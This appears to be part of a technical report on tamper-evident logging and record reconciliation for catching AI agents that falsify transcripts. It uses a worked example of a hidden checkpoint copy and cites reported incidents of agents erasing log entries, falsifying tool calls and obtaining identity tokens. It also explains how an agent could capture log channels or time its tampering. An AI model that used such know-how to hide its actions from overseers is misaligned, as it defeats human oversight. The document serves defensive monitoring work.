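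CUSTOS keeps a running hash of the log inside an enclave, a part of the processor's memory that even the operating system can't read or change. Adding an entry to the hash takes about a microsecond. The enclave signs the hash only when another machine audits the log, so CUSTOS can log more than a million events a second. Once an entry is in the hash, an intruder with administrator rights can delete it from the disk but can't produce a valid signature for the shortened log.

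In CUSTOS, the machines on a network audit one another at random and keep copies of the logs they check. In a test with 100 machines, each of which challenged four others every 10 seconds, 98.4% of audits came within 10 seconds of the same machine's previous audit. The longest gap was just under 28 seconds. CUSTOS slowed programs by 2% to 7% compared with ordinary logging and added about 3% to network traffic.

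Copies on other machines help only if the intruder doesn't control those machines too. Suppose 50 of 100 possible auditors are compromised and the lab wants four copies of each block of entries. The chance that all four go to compromised machines is

(50/100) × (49/99) × (48/98) × (47/97) ≈ 0.059

or about 6%. If only 25 are compromised, it falls to about 0.3%.

Paccagnella and colleagues also replayed a recorded attack in which the intruder erased the logs immediately after gaining administrator rights. Other machines already had copies of everything except the last two seconds, and the next audit raised the alarm three seconds later. But the lost entries showed how the intruder had gained those rights, and a lab would need them to fix the flaw. CUSTOS also can't tell tampering from a crash, so some of its alarms will be false.

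HardLog sends entries to a small append-only device attached to the machine. It treats 11 system calls as critical, including those that start a program or change permissions. The kernel holds up a critical call until the device has received its entry and all earlier ones. For the 33 other system calls it records, the program continues without waiting, and the entry arrives within a bounded delay of

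2t + c

where t is the time needed to send a full buffer and c is a small constant. The factor of two covers an entry that arrives just after the previous batch has started sending. With a 1 MB buffer, t was about 6 milliseconds and the delay stayed below 15. With a 10 MB buffer it reached 83.

HardLog slowed real programs by 6.3% on average. Ahmad and colleagues measured this against a machine with no logging, so it isn't directly comparable with the figure for CUSTOS. When the device is nearly full, HardLog pauses any program that tries to do something that must be logged. An agent that floods the log can therefore halt work on the machine, but it can't push out older entries.

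| | CUSTOS | HardLog |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on recorded entries | Detects changes; also copies entries to other machines | Prevents changes |
| Time until an entry is safe off the machine | Until the next successful audit, up to 28 seconds in the test | Before a critical event proceeds; within 15 ms for others |
| Slowdown | 2–7% over ordinary logging | 6.3% over no logging |
| Special hardware | Processor with enclaves | Separate device for each machine |

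Neither system protects entries made after an intruder controls the kernel. The logs may also contain fewer entries to protect than these figures suggest. In 2023, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues concluded that recent audit systems would not give investigators enough information after an attack, because the systems were too slow to generate entries for the vast majority of attack events.

Logging is easier for a harness than for a kernel because an agent may make only one tool call every few seconds. Waiting a few milliseconds for an outside log to confirm each entry would hardly slow the agent down, so a lab can have the harness store every call there before running it. This would also have preserved the calls that container resets at OpenAI removed from the transcripts.

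### Audit trails for agents

Few published systems for tracing agents do any of this. Wang and colleagues propose three levels of trace assurance: logged, tamper-evident and attested. The system descriptions they compared don't mention tamper protection, so they establish only the lowest level.

The survey isn't exhaustive. It covers 71 works found by following citations from 15 starting points, and a system may also have protections that its published description doesn't mention. Still, its finding agrees with Dai and colleagues' audit of agent frameworks, only one of which kept even a checksum over its log.

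*NovaFabric* (2026), one of several proposals from that year, packages a complete agent session, signs it, adds a trusted timestamp and records it in a Merkle log. The signing format comes from tools that protect software as it passes from source code to release. Those tools are designed for a fixed sequence of steps, but an agent may branch or repeat itself, so NovaFabric signs the session as a whole. Signing at the end doesn't protect the record while the session is running, when an agent would have its best chance to change it.

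*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes moving record-keeping to the service that receives an agent's call. The service would use its own key to sign a receipt for what it observed, encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a Merkle log with witnesses. The owner could then find the receipts without relying on the agent or on whoever runs it.

In the checkpoint example, the storage service would issue a receipt for the copy even if the transcript were empty. An agent with only its job's credential couldn't forge or suppress the receipt. But the receipt would identify only the credential, not who used it. Receipts also cover only participating services, and an agent that had taken over a service could use it to sign false ones. Figuera analyses the protocol's security and measures the speed of its cryptography, but doesn't show how many services would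 adopt it.

The receipts in *aiAuthZ* are QR codes with a keyed tag, and 94% of them still verified after the researchers sent them through various channels. They are weaker evidence for outsiders, though, because anyone who can check a keyed tag can also create one, so a receipt can't prove that the gateway issued it.

Internet standards may soon require agents' logs to be tamper-evident. Zhao quotes a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes those standards, in which agents' audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". The draft's minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not arguments such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet these requirements and record that an agent copied a file without recording where the copy went.

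### False entries in a perfect log

The main objection to tamper-evident logs, that they preserve a false entry just as well as a true one, is correct. Dai and colleagues showed this with aider, whose hash chain verified on falsified records.

The table shows how each mechanism handles the four ways a trace can be false. An entry may be altered or invented before or after logging, and only signed receipts help with both. For the other mechanisms, the last two columns cover only changes made after logging.

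| Mechanism | Event never recorded | Entry deleted | Entry altered | Entry invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain with no outside copy of the head | No | Only if the intruder doesn't recompute the chain; never at the end | Only if the intruder doesn't recompute the chain | Only if the intruder doesn't recompute the chain |
| Keys erased after use | No | Before the break-in, if the final tag or count is safe | Before the break-in | If backdated to before the break-in |
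| Merkle tree with witnesses | No | If a witnessed root covers it | If a witnessed root covers it | If inserted under a witnessed root |
| Signed provenance chain | No | Except the newest records | If someone else signed it | If in someone else's name |
| Write-once storage, including HardLog | No | Prevents it, once stored | Prevents it, once stored | Prevents insertion among stored entries |
| CUSTOS | No | If hashed before the break-in | If hashed before the break-in | If backdated to before the break-in |
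| Signed receipts | If the service takes part | If the service takes part | If the receipt covers the altered detail | If the service should have issued a receipt |

Receipts do better because they are a second record of the same event, which a lab can compare with the transcript.

The objection still isn't a good reason to leave a log unprotected. An agent that can rewrite its transcript at any time can wait until it knows what investigators have found, then change the record to match. With a witnessed log, it has to falsify each entry when the entry is first recorded, before it knows which other records exist. Such a log would have exposed any agent at OpenAI that succeeded in erasing earlier entries, and an outside copy would have preserved what it erased.

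A witnessed log can also help show whether someone deleted the checkpoint copy command from the transcript or the harness never recorded it. Suppose the harness sent each entry to a witnessed log as it wrote the transcript. If the log contains the command and the transcript doesn't, someone removed it from the transcript. If the log passes verification but also lacks the command, nobody deleted it after the witness signed. The lab should then look for a command that the harness never recorded or recorded as something else.

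## How are separate records compared, and how is tampering told from error?

To find a command that was never recorded in the transcript, the lab has to compare the transcript with records made elsewhere. This process, called reconciliation, involves matching entries in two or more records of the same events and explaining every difference. Most differences have innocent causes, so explaining them is usually more work than finding them.

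### The procedure

1. List the records that each kind of action should leave. Installing a package, for example, should start a process and usually a download from the mirror. A message to the user should leave nothing outside the transcript and the model's servers. A lab can build this list by running ordinary jobs in a clean container and noting which entries appear where.
2. Put all the entries in a common form, such as time, machine, account, action, object and size.
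3. Align the clocks, using events that appear in more than one record.
4. Join the entries that describe the same event. The best way is to use an identifier that the harness gives each tool call and that other services copy into their logs. Without one, an investigator has to match on time and content, such as a file's name, size or fingerprint.
5. Sort whatever is left into unexplained effects, unsupported entries and contradictions. Two entries are a contradiction if they clearly describe the same event but disagree about it.

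The second step can take a lot of work because one event may produce many entries. The agents at OpenAI split each file they posted into hundreds or thousands of pieces, so METR had to reassemble about 1.2 million entries into roughly 70,000 messages and files.

Comparing times can be even harder. METR's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Its staff looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, such as by running a command that prints the date, and interpolated between them. To test this method, they hid known times and tried to predict them. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the errors were under five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours. The test was also fairly easy, because known times tend to cluster and a hidden one usually had another nearby.

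An investigator who matches records by timestamp has to allow a window at least as wide as the likely error in the timestamps. The wider the window, the more often unrelated entries will match by accident. Matching by identifier avoids this, but the harness has to assign the identifiers, because an agent that could choose its own could give an unapproved action the identifier of an approved one.

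### The checkpoint copy in four logs

Suppose the checkpoint is 40 GB and the lab has four records of the evaluation run: the transcript, the kernel's record, the storage service's access log and a network flow log. The flow log lists the endpoints and size of each transfer but not its content. The table lines up the relevant entries by event and shows the time each system gave them.

| Transcript | Kernel record | Storage log | Flow log |
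|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:05 install package A | 14:00:06 installer connects to the mirror | – | 14:00:06 30 MB from the mirror |
| 14:00:30 install package B | 14:00:31 installer reads a file from a local cache | – | – |
| 14:02:10 run the tests and save the results | 14:02:11 test runner reads the checkpoint | 14:00:41 checkpoint read | 14:02:11 40 GB from storage |
| – | 14:10:21 helper reads the checkpoint | 14:08:51 checkpoint read | 14:10:21 40 GB from storage |
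| – | 14:10:25 helper writes a second copy | 14:08:55 new file, 40 GB | 14:10:25 40 GB to storage |
| (same command as the tests) | 14:31:41 test runner writes the results | 14:30:11 new file, 2 MB | 14:31:41 2 MB to storage |

The storage log puts the first read of the checkpoint a minute and a half before the command that caused it. It also puts both that read and the results file 90 seconds earlier than the kernel's record does. The storage clock must be 90 seconds slow, and adding 90 seconds brings all four storage entries into line. In practice, an investigator should estimate the offset from many undisputed events, since one wrong pair could shift a whole log.

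The test command accounts for one read of the checkpoint, but storage logged two. If the investigator lets a transcript entry match any number of effects, both reads will match the test command and the investigator will miss the extra one. If each expected effect can be matched only once, the second read stays unmatched. A test runner might have a good reason to read a file twice, but the kernel's record shows that a different program made the second read.

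Two differences remain. Package B looks like an unsupported entry because the flow log has no download for it, but the kernel's record shows that the installer found the package in a local cache. The lab can add this exception to its list of expected records so that it doesn't trigger the same alarm again.

The helper's read and the second copy are unexplained, and three outside records agree that they happened. The flow log also shows that the weights moved to the agent's machine and back to storage, with no transfer of similar size to an outside address. That is reassuring only if the log covers every route out of the machine, and even then the weights could be sent out later from somewhere else.

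This run contains no contradictions. An example would be the transcript listing a directory command at 14:10:20 when the kernel recorded the shell starting the helper at that moment. A contradiction is usually stronger evidence of tampering than a gap, because a crash can easily lose an entry but is unlikely to replace it with a different, plausible command.

### Joining application logs to system logs

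Investigators of ordinary break-ins also face the semantic gap between system calls and their purpose. *OmegaLog* (Hassan, Noureddine and colleagues, 2020) points out that system-call logs leave out details such as email addresses and web response codes, which appear only in application logs.

OmegaLog first analyses a program's compiled code to model how the program writes its log. While the program runs, OmegaLog intercepts its log messages, matches them to the system calls and adds them to the provenance graph. Nobody has to change the program, and the average slowdown is 12%.

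The messages also reduce dependency explosion. A web server's own log messages, for example, mark where the work on one request ends and the next begins, so an investigator needn't link every reply to every earlier request. A harness's log could mark where each tool call begins and ends in the same way.

OmegaLog is less useful for programs the agent writes itself, which may log nothing or something false.

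### Catching a participant that lies about its own log

Comparing records is harder if the storage service or another machine might also supply false ones. Distributed systems researchers have worked on this problem since well before AI agents, assuming that any computer in a network may be faulty or controlled by an attacker.

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) illustrates the problem with a computer, B, that has 10 units of storage to lend. B grants 8 units to A and 5 to C. Each reply looks valid to the computer that receives it, and only comparing the replies reveals that B has promised 13 units. B could try to hide this with a split view, keeping one log to show A and another to show C.

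In PeerReview, every message carries a signed fingerprint of the sender's log, up to and including that message. The receiver returns a signed acknowledgement that covers its own log entry for the message. Neither side can later deny the exchange without contradicting its own signature. A and C pass B's fingerprints to B's witnesses, which in this system are computers that check B's behaviour as well as its log.

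A witness asks B for every log entry between the earliest and latest fingerprints. If B kept two logs, no single chain of entries matches both sets of fingerprints. If B kept only one, the witness runs the recorded requests through its own copy of the software, and the results differ from B's log because the software would never lend 13 units when it has only 10. In both cases, the witness has proof that any other computer can check.

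PeerReview distinguishes "exposed" computers, which have provably misbehaved, from "suspected" ones, which haven't answered. A suspected computer can clear itself by answering, so no correct computer stays suspected forever, and none is ever exposed. Labs could borrow this distinction, since a log that arrives late is much weaker evidence of tampering than a log that contradicts its own signature.

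These guarantees require every faulty computer to have at least one correct witness. In a network of 1,000 computers where at most 10% are faulty, each computer needs 100 witnesses to make detection certain. If the operator accepts a one-in-a-million chance that some computer has only faulty witnesses, nine witnesses per computer are enough, according to a formula from Haeberlen and colleagues.

PeerReview has to be built into each application. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) removed this requirement by recording a whole virtual machine. The log contains the machine's messages and every input that a replay couldn't reproduce on its own, such as the exact point at which a hardware interrupt arrived. An auditor with a trusted copy of the machine's software can then replay the run and compare the outputs. An incoming message appears in the log twice, first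 when it arrives and again when the software reads it, so a replay will reveal any change made in between.

The method was tested on the video game Counterstrike, where players have good reason to distrust each other's machines. It could detect all 26 cheats the researchers had found online, but 22 of them were detectable only because of how they worked at the time. Someone could rebuild an aiming cheat, for example, to run outside the virtual machine and send false mouse movements into it. The method would detect at least four of the cheats however they were rebuilt, because they made the machine do something no correct copy of the game could do, such as firing more shots than the player had. Recording the game reduced its frame rate by 13% and produced about 148 MB of log per player per hour.

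*Secure Network Provenance* (Zhou, Fei and colleagues, 2011) describes a system meant to explain effects as well as detect faults. If an administrator asks why a suspicious route has appeared on a router, the system returns a provenance graph whose nodes are black for legitimate steps, red for misbehaviour, and yellow for steps on computers that haven't yet answered. The administrator doesn't have to trust any machine except her own.

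Zhou and colleagues built fault detection into the provenance graph itself instead of running PeerReview underneath an existing provenance system. With PeerReview underneath, an attacker could first corrupt the provenance data, which PeerReview could detect but not repair, and then attack again without leaving a visible trace.

| System | What it proves | Main assumptions | What it cannot detect |
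|---|---|---|---|
| PeerReview | A computer changed its log, kept two logs or departed from its software | Predictable software; a trusted copy to replay; one correct computer among each computer and its witnesses | False local inputs; faults that never affect a correct computer |
| Accountable virtual machines | The same, for a whole machine with unmodified software | A trusted copy of the machine's software; a single processor core in the prototype | False local inputs; flaws in the trusted copy; faults in parts of the log nobody replays |
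| Secure network provenance | An observed effect of a fault leads back to at least one faulty computer | Predictable software, apart from declared exceptions; clocks and message delays within known limits | False local inputs; secret messages between faulty computers |

Tamper-evident logs also can't detect false local inputs. In the PeerReview paper's example, a faulty weather station reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. No check on the station's log will reveal this, but readings from a second station nearby might.

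All three systems rely on replaying predictable software, but a language model's replies usually aren't predictable. A lab could get around this by treating each reply as a recorded input and replaying only the harness and the container. Zhou and colleagues allow for something similar, with special rules for steps that have unpredictable outcomes but known possible sources. The replay would expose a harness that recorded one command and ran another. It would also take a lot of computation, particularly for evaluations that use many processors at once.

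Replay can show that the transcript is false, but a successful replay wouldn't show that the checkpoint copy was acceptable. If the agent told the shell to copy a file and the shell did so, all the software worked correctly, so the lab still needs its own rules about what agents may do.

### How METR measured what its transcripts covered

METR used a much simpler comparison to find out how much of the agents' activity at OpenAI it could see. Its staff picked 100 messages at random from the message board, leaving out files, and had language-model agents search the transcripts for the tool call that wrote each one. They found the exact call for 93 messages. For six more, they found an agent that probably wrote the message, or wrote the script that did, but they didn't find the call itself. They couldn't trace the last message at all.

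From this, METR concluded that agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. A result of 93 out of 100 is compatible with a true figure between about 86% and 97%, so the second estimate is reasonable but not precise. The check also can't reveal anything an agent did without posting a message, because it starts from the board.

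An earlier attempt to match messages to transcripts had more effect on the investigation. METR then had only about 285 transcripts. Of the 15 messages it sampled about the attack on Hugging Face, it could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 such messages and traced 25%. Most of the relevant transcripts were evidently missing. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200, some of which METR already had, and METR found the falsified tool calls while working with this larger set.

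OpenAI also searched again for the original 15 messages and traced six, twice as many as METR had. The extra three had been in the transcripts all along, so a failed match may come from a flaw in the search rather than in the records.

Investigators who check a sample need to know how large it should be. If a fault affects a share p of all entries, the chance that a random sample of n entries contains at least one example is

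1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1% of entries, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one faulty entry, and a sample of 299 has a 95% chance. These are also the chances of catching the fault if the checker recognises every faulty entry. If the checker misses half of them, the lab needs a sample of 598 for a 95% chance of catching one.

Sampling is a good way to measure coverage or find common faults, but it is nearly useless for finding rare ones. If two calls out of 10 million involve tampering, a lab would have to check about 78% of all calls to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the two. Catching rare tampering therefore requires software that compares the records of every call.

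Spot checks on a virtual machine can also miss a single fault that permanently changes the machine. If the fault occurs in a part of the log that nobody replays, later parts will still replay without error, because each replay starts from the altered state.

### Innocent mismatches

Some of the messages that METR couldn't match had ordinary explanations. Three appeared after the author's transcript had ended, one about three and a half hours later. That message came from a background program that posted whenever something on the machine created a file archive. No reasonable time window would have been long enough to match it to the command that started the program.

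A container reset returns an agent's memory to an earlier state but leaves its posts on the board, so the two may no longer match. One agent found messages it had written but didn't remember sending, so asking it about the gap would not have helped, even if it had answered honestly.

Records may also differ because a transcript includes everything an agent tried to do, whereas a service may record only what succeeded. When METR built a list of messages from the transcripts, it got about 110,000, far more than the board held. Some were duplicates, but METR thinks more were attempts that failed, for instance because the message was too long.

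| Cause | Typical pattern | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Clock drift | All entries from one source are early or late by a similar amount | Estimate the offset again from undisputed events |
| Retries | One command has several effects, or several requests have one effect | Compare request identifiers |
| Dropped events | Losses rise with load and affect unrelated jobs | Look for gaps in sequence numbers |
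| Container resets | A run loses all its entries for one continuous period | Compare with the log of whatever manages the containers |
| Caching | An expected transfer is missing but its result is there | Look for a local read in the kernel's record |
| Failed attempts | The transcript has a request but the service has no change | Look for an error in the tool's output |

Tampering is more likely than an error to affect particular entries and leave their neighbours intact. This clue is useful but unreliable, because an agent may be able to cause a loss that looks accidental by triggering a reset or flooding a logger. A lab should find out what caused a reset or overload before accepting it as the explanation.

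### Sources that fall silent

A missing entry is evidence only if the source was working at the time. Security teams, who call comparing logs "log correlation", use three simple checks to find out. Gaps in sequence numbers show that entries were lost in the middle of a log. Missing heartbeats, which are short entries a source sends at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened, show that the source has stopped. A volume alarm goes off when a source is still sending entries but far fewer than usual.

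The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is replacing its guidance on log management. It published Kent and Souppaya's *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (2006) when, by its own account, many organisations were only starting to think about the subject. The draft replacement, Scarfone and Souppaya's *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023), covers planning and explicitly leaves out how to use log data. According to NIST's *Log Management* (2021) web page, last updated in November 2025, NIST was still working through public comments on the draft.

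The draft does include one relevant step, keeping an inventory of every type of log source. A lab can't notice that a source has stopped sending logs if nobody knows it should be sending them.

OpenAI (2026) described a failure of this kind in the audit logs it provides to customers, which record events such as someone creating a key or adding a user. In November 2025, the company split a large service into smaller ones and left one of them without a setting it needed to publish audit events. That service otherwise worked normally, but its audit events disappeared. An unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring, and there was no alarm for a drop in the number of events. OpenAI learned of the problem from customers on 19 February 2026 and fixed it that evening.

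A heartbeat would have caught this only if the new service had sent it along the same path as its audit events. An ordinary check that the service was running would have passed every time.

OpenAI could rebuild only part of the log from other data. It restored events of 18 types, but without attribution, because no other system had stored who performed each action. For some kinds of change, only the latest survived. OpenAI has since added alarms for drops in each type of event and is storing the missing details in its database as a second source. It also suggested that customers check their own identity and change records for the affected period.

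An investigator comparing records from those three months could have found hundreds of new keys with no matching audit event. The keys would have looked like unexplained effects, although nobody had tampered with anything. The best clue that this was not tampering would have been that the same types of event were missing for many unrelated customers.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Even a very accurate comparison will produce mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a lab's agents make 10 million tool calls a day, 0.01% of the calls produce a false mismatch, and two calls really do involve tampering. The lab gets

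10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000

false alarms and at most two true ones. Only about one alarm in 500 is real, and few security teams could investigate a thousand a day by hand.

Ranking alarms by potential harm helps analysts find some real cases sooner. Suppose an average day brings two real cases and 1,000 false alarms, and that half of the real cases but only one in 1,000 of the false alarms involve an unexplained copy of model weights. Analysts who check those alarms first will find, on average, one real case and one false alarm each day. The other real case will remain among the 999 false alarms further down the list.

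Repeated mismatches in the same run are also more suspicious than single ones. If the 10 million calls come from 100,000 runs of 100 calls each, and false mismatches occur at random, about 1,000 runs a day will have at least one but only about five will have two or more. The real number would be higher, because accidental losses come in bursts and a single reset can remove dozens of entries. Before counting, the lab also has to group entries that belong to one action, because the helper's start, read and write are three entries in the kernel's record but may all come from one missing command. Counting repeated mismatches does not help identify an agent that tampers only once.

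A lab can also measure how often each source loses entries by running a test program that performs known actions and counting the missing entries. If there are normally 1,000 mismatches a day, the count will often vary by about 30 by chance, so two real cases of tampering would not be noticeable in the total. A jump to 1,500 probably means that a logger has broken. Loss rates for particular kinds of events are more informative than the total. If the storage service has recorded all of a million large test writes, a large file with no entry deserves immediate attention, though a missing entry from a source that often drops them may not.

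### What a mismatch cannot establish

None of this explains why the records differ. For the checkpoint copy, the next place to check is the record on the servers that run the model. If a reply there contains the copy command, the agent asked for the copy, and the request was missing from the transcript by the time anyone looked. If no reply contains it, something else may have made the shell start the helper, such as a script still running from earlier.

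Even if the command is there, the agent may have made an honest mistake. If the lab kept the model's reasoning around that reply, it is the best evidence of what the agent intended. Until someone has read that reasoning, the copy is an unexplained effect. The lab can meanwhile revoke the credential and secure the file without deciding whether the agent meant harm.

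## How many records are needed, and what makes them independent?

Reconciling records can expose a false transcript only if some other record of the same event is true. An agent that controls every record of an event can make them all agree, however many there are. Before adding more logs, a lab has to work out which logs an agent could control at the same time.

### A condition for detecting a false account

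For any event e, let O(e) be the set of observation channels that must record e if they work properly. In the checkpoint example, a helper program on the agent's machine copied the weights to shared storage. For that copy, O(e) contains the kernel record, the storage log and the network flow log, but not the transcript, because a background program can copy a file long after the tool call that started the program.

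A set of channels is capturable if an agent could control all of them at once, and so delete, alter or invent their entries. If an agent can gain only one kind of access, the capturable sets are the trust domains and their subsets. If it can gain two kinds, any two trust domains combined are also capturable.

A lab can detect a false account of e if no capturable set contains all of O(e), because at least one channel in O(e) then stays outside the agent's control. That channel still has an entry for any real copy the agent hides and has none for a copy the agent invents, so reconciliation finds a mismatch in both cases. If some capturable set does contain all of O(e), the agent can make every channel in O(e) match its false account.

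### Deciding which account is true

If two records disagree and the agent could have tampered with either, the records alone can't show which is false. Suppose a copy should appear in both the kernel record and the flow log but appears only in the kernel record. The agent may have deleted the entry from the flow log or added a false one to the kernel record.

To decide which account is true, a lab needs the stronger condition that no two capturable sets together contain all of O(e). An investigator can then test each account by checking whether an agent could have captured every channel in O(e) that contradicts it. The true account passes because only captured channels contradict it. For a false account to pass, the channels that contradict it would have to form a capturable set. But they include every channel the agent didn't capture, so that set and the set the agent did capture would together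 contain all of O(e), which the condition rules out.

In the simplest case, an agent could capture any f channels but no more. The lab then needs f + 1 channels to detect a false account and 2f + 1 to decide which account is true. If the agent could capture one channel, for example, the lab needs two channels to detect a false account and three to decide which is true. For each additional channel that might be visibly out of service for ordinary reasons, the lab needs one more channel for either purpose.

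Signatures can lower the number of channels needed to decide what happened. If each entry is signed with a key stored elsewhere, an agent that captures a channel can delete entries but can't forge them. One surviving entry then proves that the event happened, so f + 1 channels are enough to decide what happened as well as to detect tampering.

Computer scientists have used sets instead of counts for this kind of problem since the 1990s. In *Byzantine quorum systems*, Malkhi and Reiter (1998) studied data stored on several servers, some of which an attacker may control. They list the sets of servers that might fail together and call this list a fail-prone system. They note that servers with the same administrators, or with identical hardware and software, may belong in one set. A reader accepts a value only if the servers that returned it could not all be faulty. In the counting version, where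 up to f servers may be faulty, at least f + 1 servers must return the value.

Malkhi and Reiter require more than 4f servers in total because messages may take any length of time, so a reader can't wait for every server to answer. With f = 1 and five servers, each read or write involves four of them. Any two groups of four have at least three servers in common, which is 2f + 1 again. An investigator who can wait for every log doesn't need the extra servers.

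Cryptographers call a similar list an adversary structure. In *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*, Hirt and Maurer (2000) considered players who compute something together without trusting one another. If the adversary only reads what the players it has corrupted know, perfect security is possible exactly when no two sets in the structure together include all the players. The condition becomes no three sets if the adversary also controls what those players do. The two-set condition is enough for a lab, even against an agent that falsifies records, because the lab has an investigator it trusts and doesn't have to keep the entries secret from the channels.

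### Five logs and a shared administrator account

Suppose a lab has five channels: the transcript, the kernel record, the storage log, the flow log and the model servers' record of requests and replies. An agent could gain any one of three kinds of access, each of which defines a trust domain:

- Administrator rights on the agent's machine would give it the transcript and the kernel record.
- The log administrators' account would give it the storage log and the flow log.
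- Administrator rights on the model servers would give it their record.

A single administrator account can edit both the storage log and the network log, because both are sent to the same server. The logs are therefore not fully redundant, even though they come from different machines and separate teams run the storage service and the network.

The lab can fix this without adding a channel by moving the flow log to the team that runs the model servers, whose administrators have no access to the storage log. There are still three trust domains, but the storage log no longer shares one.

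| Event | Channels that must record it | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program on the agent's machine copies the checkpoint | Kernel record, storage log, flow log | Lab can detect a false account but not decide | Lab can detect and decide |
| Someone downloads the checkpoint to a machine with no kernel recorder | Storage log, flow log | Agent can hide it | Lab can detect a false account but not decide |
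| A model's reply asks for the copy | Transcript, model servers' record | Lab can detect a false account but not decide | Same as before |

Before the repair, a majority vote among the three channels could give the wrong answer about the copy. An agent with the log administrators' account could delete the record of the copy from both logs. Only the third channel would then correctly show that the copy was made.

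The lab's ability to catch tampering therefore depends on the number of trust domains among the channels in O(e). If the domains don't overlap and an agent could gain control of any f of them, the lab needs channels from f + 1 domains to detect a false account and from 2f + 1 to decide which account is true.

In practice, trust domains often overlap, because more than one kind of access may be enough to change a log. For example, if every administrator signs in through one identity service, whoever controls that service may be able to act as any of them. All five logs would then be in one trust domain, even if different teams run them. The risk is realistic, since OpenAI reports that on 19 July its agents obtained tokens for its identity service, its store of secrets and the platform that builds and tests its container software.

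### Common-cause failure

Channels can also fail together by accident. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several components that were supposed to back each other up. For logs, the cause might be a full disk, a bug in a shared library or a wrong setting sent to every machine.

Suppose each of three channels fails to record an event with probability 0.05. If the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, or about 0.0001. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all three. That cause has probability 0.005, and each channel fails on its own with probability of about 0.045. The chance of losing all three records is now about

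0.005 + 0.045³ ≈ 0.005

or roughly 40 times as high. A fourth channel with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too. Reducing the shared part from a tenth of failures to a hundredth would help much more, bringing the total down to about 0.0006.

Even the higher figure is optimistic if an agent is choosing what to attack. The calculation treats failures as random, but an agent with the log administrators' account can make both logs fail whenever it likes, however rarely they fail by accident.

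An agent can also choose when to tamper. If each of three channels is down 5% of the time, independently, all three are down together for about 66 minutes a year. An accident is unlikely to happen in those minutes, but an agent that can see which channels are down can wait for them. Such probabilities help predict accidental losses, but for tampering, a lab should work with capturable sets and assume that the agent will find the worst one.

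### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Giving each channel to a different team doesn't make the channels fail independently. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that the versions would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before they ran it on one million inputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), if the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input for about 127 inputs. The actual number was 1,255. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently,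 and the same team later traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. In 81 of the 146 pairs where the versions were in different languages and both failed at least once, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

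Many of these versions made the same geometric error. They needed the smallest circle that encloses three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Changing the model or the language didn't reliably prevent this. Failures of this kind appeared in all three languages and under several harnesses, although 27 of the 48 versions had no failures. Every agent worked from the same specification, and many of the shared failures came from its hard or ambiguous parts.

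Loggers are also built to a specification, the list of events they should record. If two teams build loggers from the same list, both will miss an event that isn't on it. A lab that asks several coding agents to write its loggers should expect some shared mistakes as well.

When Ron and colleagues had the versions vote in every possible group of three, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all single-version failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs, because its members shared a mistake. So redundancy helps even when failures are correlated, but mainly against faults the versions don't share.

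Neither experiment involved an attacker, and both used the same small program, so their numbers don't carry over to logs. A lab couldn't easily measure its own rate of joint failures either. To show with 95% confidence that they occur less than once in a million events, it would need about three million trials without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the reliability levels that life-critical software needs, and they didn't think arguments from judgement were strong enough either.

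### Quantities that have to add up

Some measurements can be checked against one another because a physical law connects them. For example, the electricity flowing into a junction has to equal the electricity flowing out. Grid operators usually have more meters than they need, so they can look for readings that don't fit the rest.

In the simplified model that engineers often use, the readings z depend on the unknown state of the grid x through

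z = Hx + measurement error

where the matrix H describes the layout of the grid. Software finds the state x̂ that fits the readings best, and raises an alarm if the remaining differences, z − Hx̂, are too large.

*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) shows that an attacker can pass this check. If the attacker knows H and adds Hc to the readings, for any c, the false readings fit the state x̂ + c exactly as well as the true ones fit x̂. In simulations of a grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually had to control only 10 meters to plant a particular false value for one variable. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would struggle to get the grid's current layout and reach the meters, and that the simplified model is less accurate for large grids.

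*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba et al., 2010) shows that protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. A basic set has just enough meters to determine the whole state, so any false change to the state estimate would require changing at least one protected reading. If the protected meters leave any part of the state undetermined, an attacker who controls all the other meters can falsify the estimate of that part and adjust their readings to match.

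The same reasoning applies to bytes. Suppose three machines send data through a gateway, and all four count the bytes that pass through them. An agent on machine A sends out a 40 GB checkpoint along with 5 GB of ordinary traffic, then tries to hide the checkpoint by changing the counters.

| Counters the agent changes | A | B | C | Gateway | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
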